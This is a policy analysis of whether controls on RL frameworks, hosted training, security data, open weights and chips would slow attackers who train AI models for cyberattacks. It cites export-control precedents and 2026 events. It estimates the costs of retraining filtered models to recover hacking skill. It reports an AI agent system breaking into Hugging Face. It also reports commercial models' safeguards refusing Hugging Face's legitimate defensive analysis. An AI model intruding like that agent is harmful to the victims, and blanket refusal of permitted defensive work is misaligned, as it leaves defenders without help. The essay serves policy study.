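The United States classed strong encryption as a munition until 1996 and required licences to export it. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. The export controls did not cover books, so supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a working program. In Australia, beyond the reach of American rules, two programmers wrote SSLeay, a free library for securing web connections. It developed into OpenSSL, which websites worldwide still use.

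The controls had more effect on companies. To sell their products abroad, American software companies shipped versions with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995, a French researcher took eight days to break one by trying keys on ordinary workstations and a few more powerful machines. Many people outside the United States used this weaker protection for years because it came with their web browser, although anyone who wanted strong encryption and knew where to look could get it.

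A restriction on RL frameworks would probably divide users in the same way. Companies that rely on a supported product would comply or fall behind, and determined attackers would find a copy. The United States gave up most of its controls on public encryption code in January 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

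RL software differs from PGP in one way that would make restriction more effective. A copy of PGP from 1991 could keep encrypting messages for years, but an RL framework needs updates to handle new models. If a control stopped those updates, old copies would gradually become less useful.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. In December 2013, they agreed to control software for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it. They mainly wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

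The wording also covered much of what defenders do. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to explain to a foreign company how an attacker could use it, and that explanation might count as technology for developing intrusion software. When Commerce proposed an American version in 2015, it received hundreds of mostly critical comments and withdrew the proposal. In the same year, Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan because it found the rules too difficult to comply with. Such contests pay researchers to reveal flaws so that software companies can fix them.

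In 2017, the member countries narrowed the controls by exempting people who share details of a flaw to get it fixed or who are responding to an attack. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The controls gave governments some power over companies. Italy, for instance, withdrew the general export licence of the surveillance company Hacking Team in 2016. But the spyware trade continued, partly from countries outside the arrangement, such as Israel.

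Two features of this episode count against controlling RL frameworks. First, Wassenaar's rules exclude software in the public domain, so even governments worried enough to control intrusion tools left Metasploit, a free and widely used hacking toolkit, uncontrolled. Second, the drafters needed four years to separate attack from defence in software whose whole purpose is breaking into computers. An RL framework contains nothing specific to security, and the same code can train a model to solve arithmetic problems or to attack a network, so no wording could separate the two uses based on the software alone.

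### The campaign against copied Cobalt Strike

The best precedent for restriction is the more recent case of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security testers use to imitate an intruder inside a client's network. Criminals have long used cracked copies, often of old versions, to spread ransomware. In 2023, the program's owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft and an association of healthcare organisations in a campaign to remove these copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) described the campaign as a change from the company's usual work against particular families of malware.

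A court order let the partners ask internet providers to take servers offline, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Police forces in several countries joined them. In July 2024, an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, which took down 593 (86%). In early 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 web domains. By then, malicious servers stayed online for an average of less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

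Fortra's figures concern its own campaign and include only the copies that investigators could see. Criminals might have hidden their servers better or switched to another program, and some attackers had begun to adopt Sliver, a free alternative, before the campaign started. An 80% drop in unauthorised copies therefore does not mean an 80% drop in attacks. Still, the drop is large and shows that a determined owner can make a dangerous program much harder to misuse, even after copies have spread.

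Most of the conditions that made it possible to act against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike don't apply to an RL framework such as verl. Fortra owns Cobalt Strike and chooses whom to sell it to, so a cracked copy is illegal whatever its user does with it. Verl's licence lets anyone use and share it, so every copy is legal. A court would need evidence that someone was using a copy for a crime before it could act against it.

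Misuse would also be much harder to detect. Attackers using Cobalt Strike control infected machines from a server on the internet, which investigators can search for. A training run on private chips exposes no such server, and by the time the finished model appears in an attack, the attacker no longer needs the framework. Fortra can also improve its protection against cracking with each new version, while the maintainers of an open library publish all its code, so an attacker could remove any such protection.

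Fortra's campaign also left security testers free to buy the program. It distinguished paying customers from criminals, which a ban on a free library cannot do.

### How long a restriction would delay an attacker

No restriction would keep RL software away from everyone permanently, so its value depends on the delay it causes. The estimate below is original reasoning, not a published finding. An attacker who cannot get the newest framework has three options, and will presumably choose the fastest:

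delay = min(a, b, c)

Here a is the extra time needed to train the model with the last public version of the framework, and b is the extra time needed to write a replacement or get one elsewhere. c is the time from the day the attacker would have finished training without the restriction to the day someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability.

At present, a is zero for most projects because the public frameworks are already good enough. A restriction can delay someone only after the last public version is no longer adequate, which could take a long time. An attacker who saves a copy of GLM-5.3 and a framework that can train it can use the two together for as long as suitable chips exist. The attacker would need a newer framework only to train a new kind of model or use a new method that the saved one does not support.

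The figures in the earlier budget imply that b is eleven months, or perhaps one month with a coding agent. It could be days if a foreign organisation still published its framework or somebody leaked one. Once one replacement is public, b falls for every other attacker.

AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models, which limits c. If this pattern continues, an attacker who matched the best closed model on the day of its release would have a lead of four to seven months before open-weight models caught up, and a software restriction could take away at most that lead. An attacker who needed three months to match the closed model would have a lead of only one to four months, and one who needed nine would have none.

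In the table below, the figures for b come from the earlier budget, and five months for c is within AISI's range. The eight-month figure for adapting an outdated framework is an assumption.

| Situation | Adapt the last public version (a) | Replace it (b) | Wait for an open-weight model (c) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last public version still works | 0 months | 11 months | 5 months | None |
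| It is outdated, but an engineer with a coding agent can replace it | 8 months | 1 month | 5 months | 1 month |
| It is outdated, and the replacement takes a year to write | 8 months | 11 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| As above, but developers have stopped releasing capable open-weight models | 8 months | 11 months | No limit | 8 months |

The first row describes the situation today, so the fifth premise is false for existing libraries, and restricting them would cause little or no delay.

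The last row shows how this could change. As long as capable open-weight models keep appearing, restricting the software delays attackers by a few months at most, however well the restriction works. If the releases stop, the delay depends only on how quickly attackers can adapt or replace the software. Releases were continuing in October 2026. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under China's new rules and gone ahead with open-source releases, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. But the decisions by Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot that Ding and Anderson reported suggest a move away from open releases.

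An end to open releases would also have a partly offsetting effect. Frameworks become outdated mainly because new models have new designs. If nobody publishes new models, the last public framework will continue to work with every model attackers can get, and *a* will stay close to zero for longer. The eight-month delay therefore applies only if an attacker needs a new training method, not just support for a new model.

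Restricting training software could delay an attacker by more than AISI's lag if the attacker wanted an ability that general models never acquire, such as skill with one unusual industrial controller. But the attacker could train an existing model with an old framework, so the restriction would still achieve little unless the project needed something new.

### The case for restricting anyway

The best argument for restriction is that the delay, though short, would be worth having because defenders can do a great deal in a few weeks. In Epoch's test, GLM-5.3 could attack about six weeks' worth of Firefox versions before Mozilla fixed the flaw, so a delay of that length can determine whether a flaw has been fixed by the time an attacker can exploit it. Restricting training software would not have helped in that case, because the model was already free to download. It might help if attackers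 could get such a model only by training one.

Future frameworks may also matter more than today's. If a later tool could reliably write complete training jobs for large models and security tasks, as Danau5tin's agent sometimes does for very small models, downloading it would give criminal groups most of the skill they now lack. A restriction would also work best before the tool was released, because no copies would be in circulation and the export rules would still apply to it.

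Less skilled people are also the easiest to deter. They depend on installation guides and ready-made examples, and if a framework disappeared from the usual sites, many would give up rather than write their own or search obscure servers for a trustworthy copy. A restriction could therefore reduce the number of people who try, even if it didn't stop any intelligence service.

This last point is true, but it applies to the people who would gain least from RL. Someone who cannot replace a missing framework probably cannot build a realistic security environment either. They can already download a capable model and connect it to ARTEX, which is quicker and works better than training. The argument about future tools is stronger. It supports asking developers to think carefully before releasing software that automates all of security training, which is a much smaller request than restricting general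 RL libraries.

### Who would pay for the delay

According to CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, officials try to avoid both controlling too little, which can give adversaries military capabilities, and controlling too much. Controlling RL frameworks too much would mainly harm people who obey the law.

Universities would lose the most, because their researchers need to run and compare one another's code. Small firms like the insurer in the earlier budget would also lose, because they would have to pay for the engineering themselves. Tech Policy Press points out that contributors on several continents maintain open-source frameworks and warns that sweeping export controls could split this community. Foreign developers would then have more reason to build alternatives that American rules do not cover. Just Security similarly argues against export controls on open-source models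 and expects such controls to be "porous and ineffective".

Defenders would also lose a cheap way to make their own tools. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, two NVIDIA researchers presented AgentBreaker, an open-source program that attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses. It can use any of several models, but leading commercial ones are expensive to run and sometimes refuse the work. The researchers therefore used LoRA to train a 30-billion-parameter open model from NVIDIA on about 5,000 examples of attacks against simulated agents.

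SC Media, a security news site, reports that training raised the model's exploit success rate from 52.4% to 66.1%, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 68.2%. Its attack success rate reached 14%, compared with 16.1% for Opus. According to the researchers, each run cost 75 to 125 times less than with a leading commercial model. At that rate, a large organisation might pay just over $1,000 for testing that would otherwise cost $100,000. These are NVIDIA's own results, and the company benefits when people run models on their own chips. But the saving is similar to what Normann and colleagues found for their small security model. A defender who can test a hundred times as often for the same money is likely to find more weaknesses.

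The biggest difficulty for AgentBreaker's developers was getting training data. They used supervised fine-tuning, not RL, so a restriction limited to RL frameworks would not have affected them, and it would not affect attackers who trained the same way. To cover those attackers, a government would also have to restrict ordinary fine-tuning software, and AgentBreaker's developers would then need permission to do their work.

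## Restricting hosted training, security training data, model weights and chips

RL frameworks are hard to restrict because anyone can copy them. A training project also needs chips, a starting model and security tasks, and some people rent the whole training process from a hosted service. Governments may have more success restricting these inputs. A restriction is most likely to work if the input has only a few suppliers, and they can see how customers use it and can withdraw it. It also has to leave defenders with the tools they need.

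### Hosted training services

Few companies offer RL as a service, and each can see far more of what its customers do than the maintainers of a free framework can. The model generates every attempt on the company's chips, so the company can read the commands the model writes and see how the customer scores each attempt. It can also stop a run at any point. It loses this control once the customer downloads the finished model or LoRA adapter.

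Deciding whom to stop is harder, because a criminal group and a security firm that tests its clients' networks might submit nearly identical tasks. The company would have to check who its customers are as well as what they train. Companies that sell access to finished models already do this for security work. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, OpenAI and Anthropic both limit access to their models with the strongest security skills, OpenAI through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and Anthropic through Project Glasswing.

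A company needs such checks in place before a government demands them. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Khawam recounts that the company switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Nobody could switch off a published framework in this way.

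A hosted training service could face the same problem. Thinking Machines admitted Tinker's first customers from a waiting list, which gives a company time to examine each applicant. A service that anyone can join immediately needs faster checks, which are easier to get around.

A customer refused by every hosted training service could still train a model independently. SkyRL can already run programs written for Tinker, so the customer would mainly need chips. One H100 can hold the weights of a model with 30 billion parameters. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would fill the memory of 25 H100s. Renting those for ten days would cost $15,000 to $18,000 at the prices assumed earlier, not counting the extra memory needed for the text. The customer would also have to keep the system running, which might stop a hobbyist but not a criminal group with $1 million.

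Customer checks therefore limit only people who want to train a large model and lack the money or skill to do it themselves. The checks still seem worthwhile, because they are only a small burden on legitimate customers and a hosted service helps an unskilled person more than a free library does.

### Taking security tasks out of a model's training

Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro is an unusually well-documented attempt to control security data and environments. Moonshot announced the model in late October 2026, described it as being in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November.

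During development, Moonshot found security material, including vulnerability research tasks, in its mid-training data and RL environments, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and the final tuning. The company removed the security material and kept the general programming material.

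Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without these measures. In its internal test, the models had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the filtered one 81.0%, which was still higher than the score of the model's predecessor. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the results.

If the figures are right, filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. The increase matters most to an attacker who gets only one chance, since someone working offline could often try again.

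The effect seems small beside the gain that Z.ai reported from expanding GLM-5.3's post-training. One likely reason is that Moonshot's test was too easy. The unfiltered model already scored close to the maximum, so a harder test might have shown a larger loss. Another likely reason is that Moonshot kept ordinary programming data, from which a model can learn much of what it needs to exploit simple flaws.

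Moonshot also set itself a modest goal, saying it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model can meet that standard and still be as dangerous as the strongest one already available, and GLM-5.3 had been public for about two months.

Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can try to train the missing skill back in. The model is a good candidate for RL because it already succeeds at most of the tasks in Moonshot's test and would probably succeed occasionally at many harder ones. The public frameworks that support mixture-of-experts models provide most of the software. But the weights would fill about 75 H100s at two bytes per parameter, and renting those for ten days would cost $45,000 to $54,000. They would also need security environments to replace the ones Moonshot removed. Recovering all the skill lost to filtering would add 9.5 points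 on Moonshot's test, so the effort would make sense only for someone who expected to go well beyond the unfiltered version.

Research on biological threats suggests that filtering training data can be hard to reverse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models safeguarded only after pretraining. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

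Filtering will probably be easier to reverse in security than in biology. The biology experiment removed facts, and a model cannot work out most facts about a pathogen by trial and error. But a model that can program can often discover how to exploit a flaw that way, and RL supports this kind of learning. Moonshot's filtered model also kept most of the ability, so a trainer could build on it. Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, who thinks removing such material balances cost and effectiveness well but says no current method eliminates the risk.

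A government could also restrict the sale of security environments, which even well-funded developers pay for. A seller such as Bugcrowd could check its buyers, but it could not easily take back a copy it had delivered. It would keep more control by running the environments on its own machines and letting approved customers connect to them. These restrictions would not cover public collections, such as CyberGym and the CTF challenges that Zhuo and colleagues prepared.

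SC Media reports that AgentBreaker's developers were short of training data and had AI generate simulated agents as targets, because building thousands of real ones would have taken too long. Attackers who could not buy data might do something similar, although a simulated agent is much simpler to produce than a working copy of a corporate network.

Large defenders would lose little if a government restricted outside data. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, Microsoft built its security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, on decades of its own records and uses RL to improve it as new vulnerabilities appear. The model handles 90% of routine vulnerability scanning and leaves the hardest 10% to the more expensive GPT-5.4. A small security firm has no comparable records and would depend on environments that the restriction had made harder to buy.

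### Developers who withhold or weaken their models

Withholding a capable model's weights affects attackers more directly than withholding training data, because most attackers use finished models. Only a few companies can produce an open-weight model close to the best closed ones. Each can choose whether to publish its weights but cannot withdraw them afterwards. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that people found could generate child sexual abuse material. It is no longer officially available but still circulates widely.

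A licence does not solve this problem. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot and some successful products to display its branding. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that these conditions do not apply to internal use, in which the user gives nobody else access to the model or its outputs. The conditions protect Moonshot's business and would not stop an attacker, even one who complied with them.

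In late 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship Qwen model, and Tencent removed some security functions from Hy4. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would become skilled enough in security, and soon in biology, to do real harm. Z.ai had taken a milder approach in August, reviewing GLM-5.3's security risks and warning organisations about vulnerabilities before releasing the weights.

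DeepSeek went further on paper. On 3 December, it published a policy setting out when it would not release a model's weights. DeepSeek tests each model it plans to publish without the safeguards on its hosted service, because people who download the weights do not get those safeguards. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, the model receives one of three ratings, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes as follows:

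| Rating | The model's ability | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading models | Committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

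The committee must have at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and staff, though it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek would therefore judge its own models and keep the evidence for an L3 release in internal records.

The policy's status is also uncertain. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from a Shanghai news site, reports that DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by 4 December and summarises it from copies others had saved. DeepSeek may not have abandoned the policy, but outsiders can hardly hold the company to a text it no longer displays. Even so, the policy was a change for DeepSeek. A year earlier, Transformer had criticised the company because the documentation for its V3.2 model mentioned no pre-release safety tests.

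DeepSeek's ratings also share a weakness with Moonshot's goal, because both depend on what other developers have published. DeepSeek's threshold for extra scrutiny rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model. Once GLM-5.3 was available, for example, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker model after only the usual assessment. An attacker needs only one good model, so the least cautious leading developer largely determines what attackers can get.

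### China's draft export rules

A government could impose the same limits on every developer in its country. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk (2026):

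- The developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

Core technology includes the weights, important versions saved during training, source code, and methods for making training more efficient. The draft would also ban the export of AI technology for generating and altering malware and restrict AI tools that help people find vulnerabilities.

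The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would apply to training code only if the code was for a covered model and the developer had not yet published it. A future version of slime might therefore need a licence if Z.ai had used it to train a covered model. Z.ai would probably get one, because a commerce ministry spokesperson quoted by Global Times promised automatic licences for open-source development. Under an automatic licence, a company can go ahead with an export once it has registered it.

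The tests are a poor measure of the danger of cyberattacks. ChinaTalk found that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26 calculations. Four, including Kimi K3, had at least 2 trillion parameters. None of the four came from Z.ai, so its GLM-5.3 would count only if it made a top-ten list, despite its skill at cyberattacks. The draft does not name an organisation to produce the rankings, and existing rankings often disagree. Developers could also avoid the rules by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters or rushing to publish it before the rules take effect.

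Under the draft, installing a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreign customers use it through a website or app would not, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This distinction makes sense for security because a developer can monitor and ban online users.

The ministries started requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies on the day they published the draft. So far, registration has not stopped open releases. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax said it had registered some of its recent and forthcoming models for open release and use abroad. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) reports that the state media announcement about DeepSeek and MiniMax named no models or destination countries, so the announcement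 does not show how the ministries would treat a model with unusually strong cyberattack skills.

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft, but they reported that developers were already reducing their models' attack skills after the proposal. The proposal cannot fully explain this, because Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the ministries published the draft and must have filtered the training data well before then. But Moonshot may have known about the revisions in advance, since The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) notes that officials had been preparing them since the first half of the year and had consulted companies.

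### Hugging Face's use of an open model

Limits on weights also affect defenders, as an attack on Hugging Face showed. An AI agent system broke into the company over the weekend of 11 July 2026, and Hugging Face then used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Staff started with leading commercial models, but safeguards blocked much of the work because it involved attack commands and exploits. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, running on the company's own machines.

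The commercial models, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. The attacking agents turned out to be OpenAI's. On 21 July, ten days after the start of that weekend, OpenAI said it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the safeguards needed to change but opposed simply removing them. He wanted companies to decide which customers could use which abilities.

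Kothari's approach would have helped if OpenAI or Anthropic had approved Hugging Face before the attack. But running GLM-5.2 also kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials on Hugging Face's own systems, which Kothari's approach would not have done. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it.

The incident is a stronger argument against blanket refusals than against withholding the most capable new weights. Hugging Face needed a model that it could run privately and that would not refuse the work. GLM-5.2 was good enough, although it was about four months behind the best closed models, and copies of it will remain available even if Z.ai never publishes another model. Withholding new weights would do more harm to defenders who search for unknown flaws, because they want to find those flaws before attackers with the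 best models do.

### Chips and compute thresholds

NVIDIA designs most of the chips used to train large models, so chips come from fewer suppliers than the other inputs. But an attacker needs very few chips. Muzsai and colleagues trained their security model on one, and Kong and colleagues used two. A company that rents out chips can see how many a customer uses and for how long, but usually not what the customer trains. Export controls may not stop large purchases either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to NVIDIA's GB300 chips despite American export controls.

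Some rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, for example, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second at full speed. Assuming that training uses 40% of that speed, one chip-hour provides:

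0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 calculations

ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 calculations. The table compares a run of that size with runs on the earlier budgets.

| Further training | Chip-hours | Share of the original compute |
|---|---|---|
| The insurance company's final run | 7,680 | 0.06% |
| The long run on an 8-billion-parameter model | 100,000 | 0.7% |
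| Everything $1 million can rent, at $3 an hour | 333,000 | 2.4% |
| The European limit | 4.6 million | 33% |

Reaching the limit would cost $12 million to $14 million in rent, so an attacker with $1 million could spend it all on RL and stay far below the limit. The true shares are probably even lower, because much of the time in RL training goes to generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than this calculation assumes.

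The limit is also lowest for the least capable models. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, or about 7 × 10^23 in total for this model. A third of that would be roughly 170,000 chip-hours. Someone retraining a small, weak model would reach the limit with less than a twenty-fifth of the computing needed to reach it with one of the largest Chinese models. The Commission's guideline is meant to determine which companies must document their models and take on similar duties, not to find criminals.

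Lowering the limit enough to cover an attacker's project would also cover thousands of harmless ones. At 0.06% of the original compute, the insurance company would have to comply to process its documents. Counting the original training together with the modification would be worse, because a student who trained a tiny adapter for a very large model would exceed the limit. A compute limit can't distinguish an attacker's run from the insurer's, because the runs differ in their tasks rather than their size. A rule based on the results of security tests would target the danger more directly, but someone would have to test the finished model, and an attacker training on private chips would not submit it for testing.

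Chip controls have more effect on the developers who supply the starting models. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers still have less computing power than American ones. They partly compensate with mixture-of-experts models, which is one reason training compute understates how capable their models are. If a chip shortage delayed the next GLM or Kimi model by three months, it would also delay everyone who planned to download and retrain it, including defenders.
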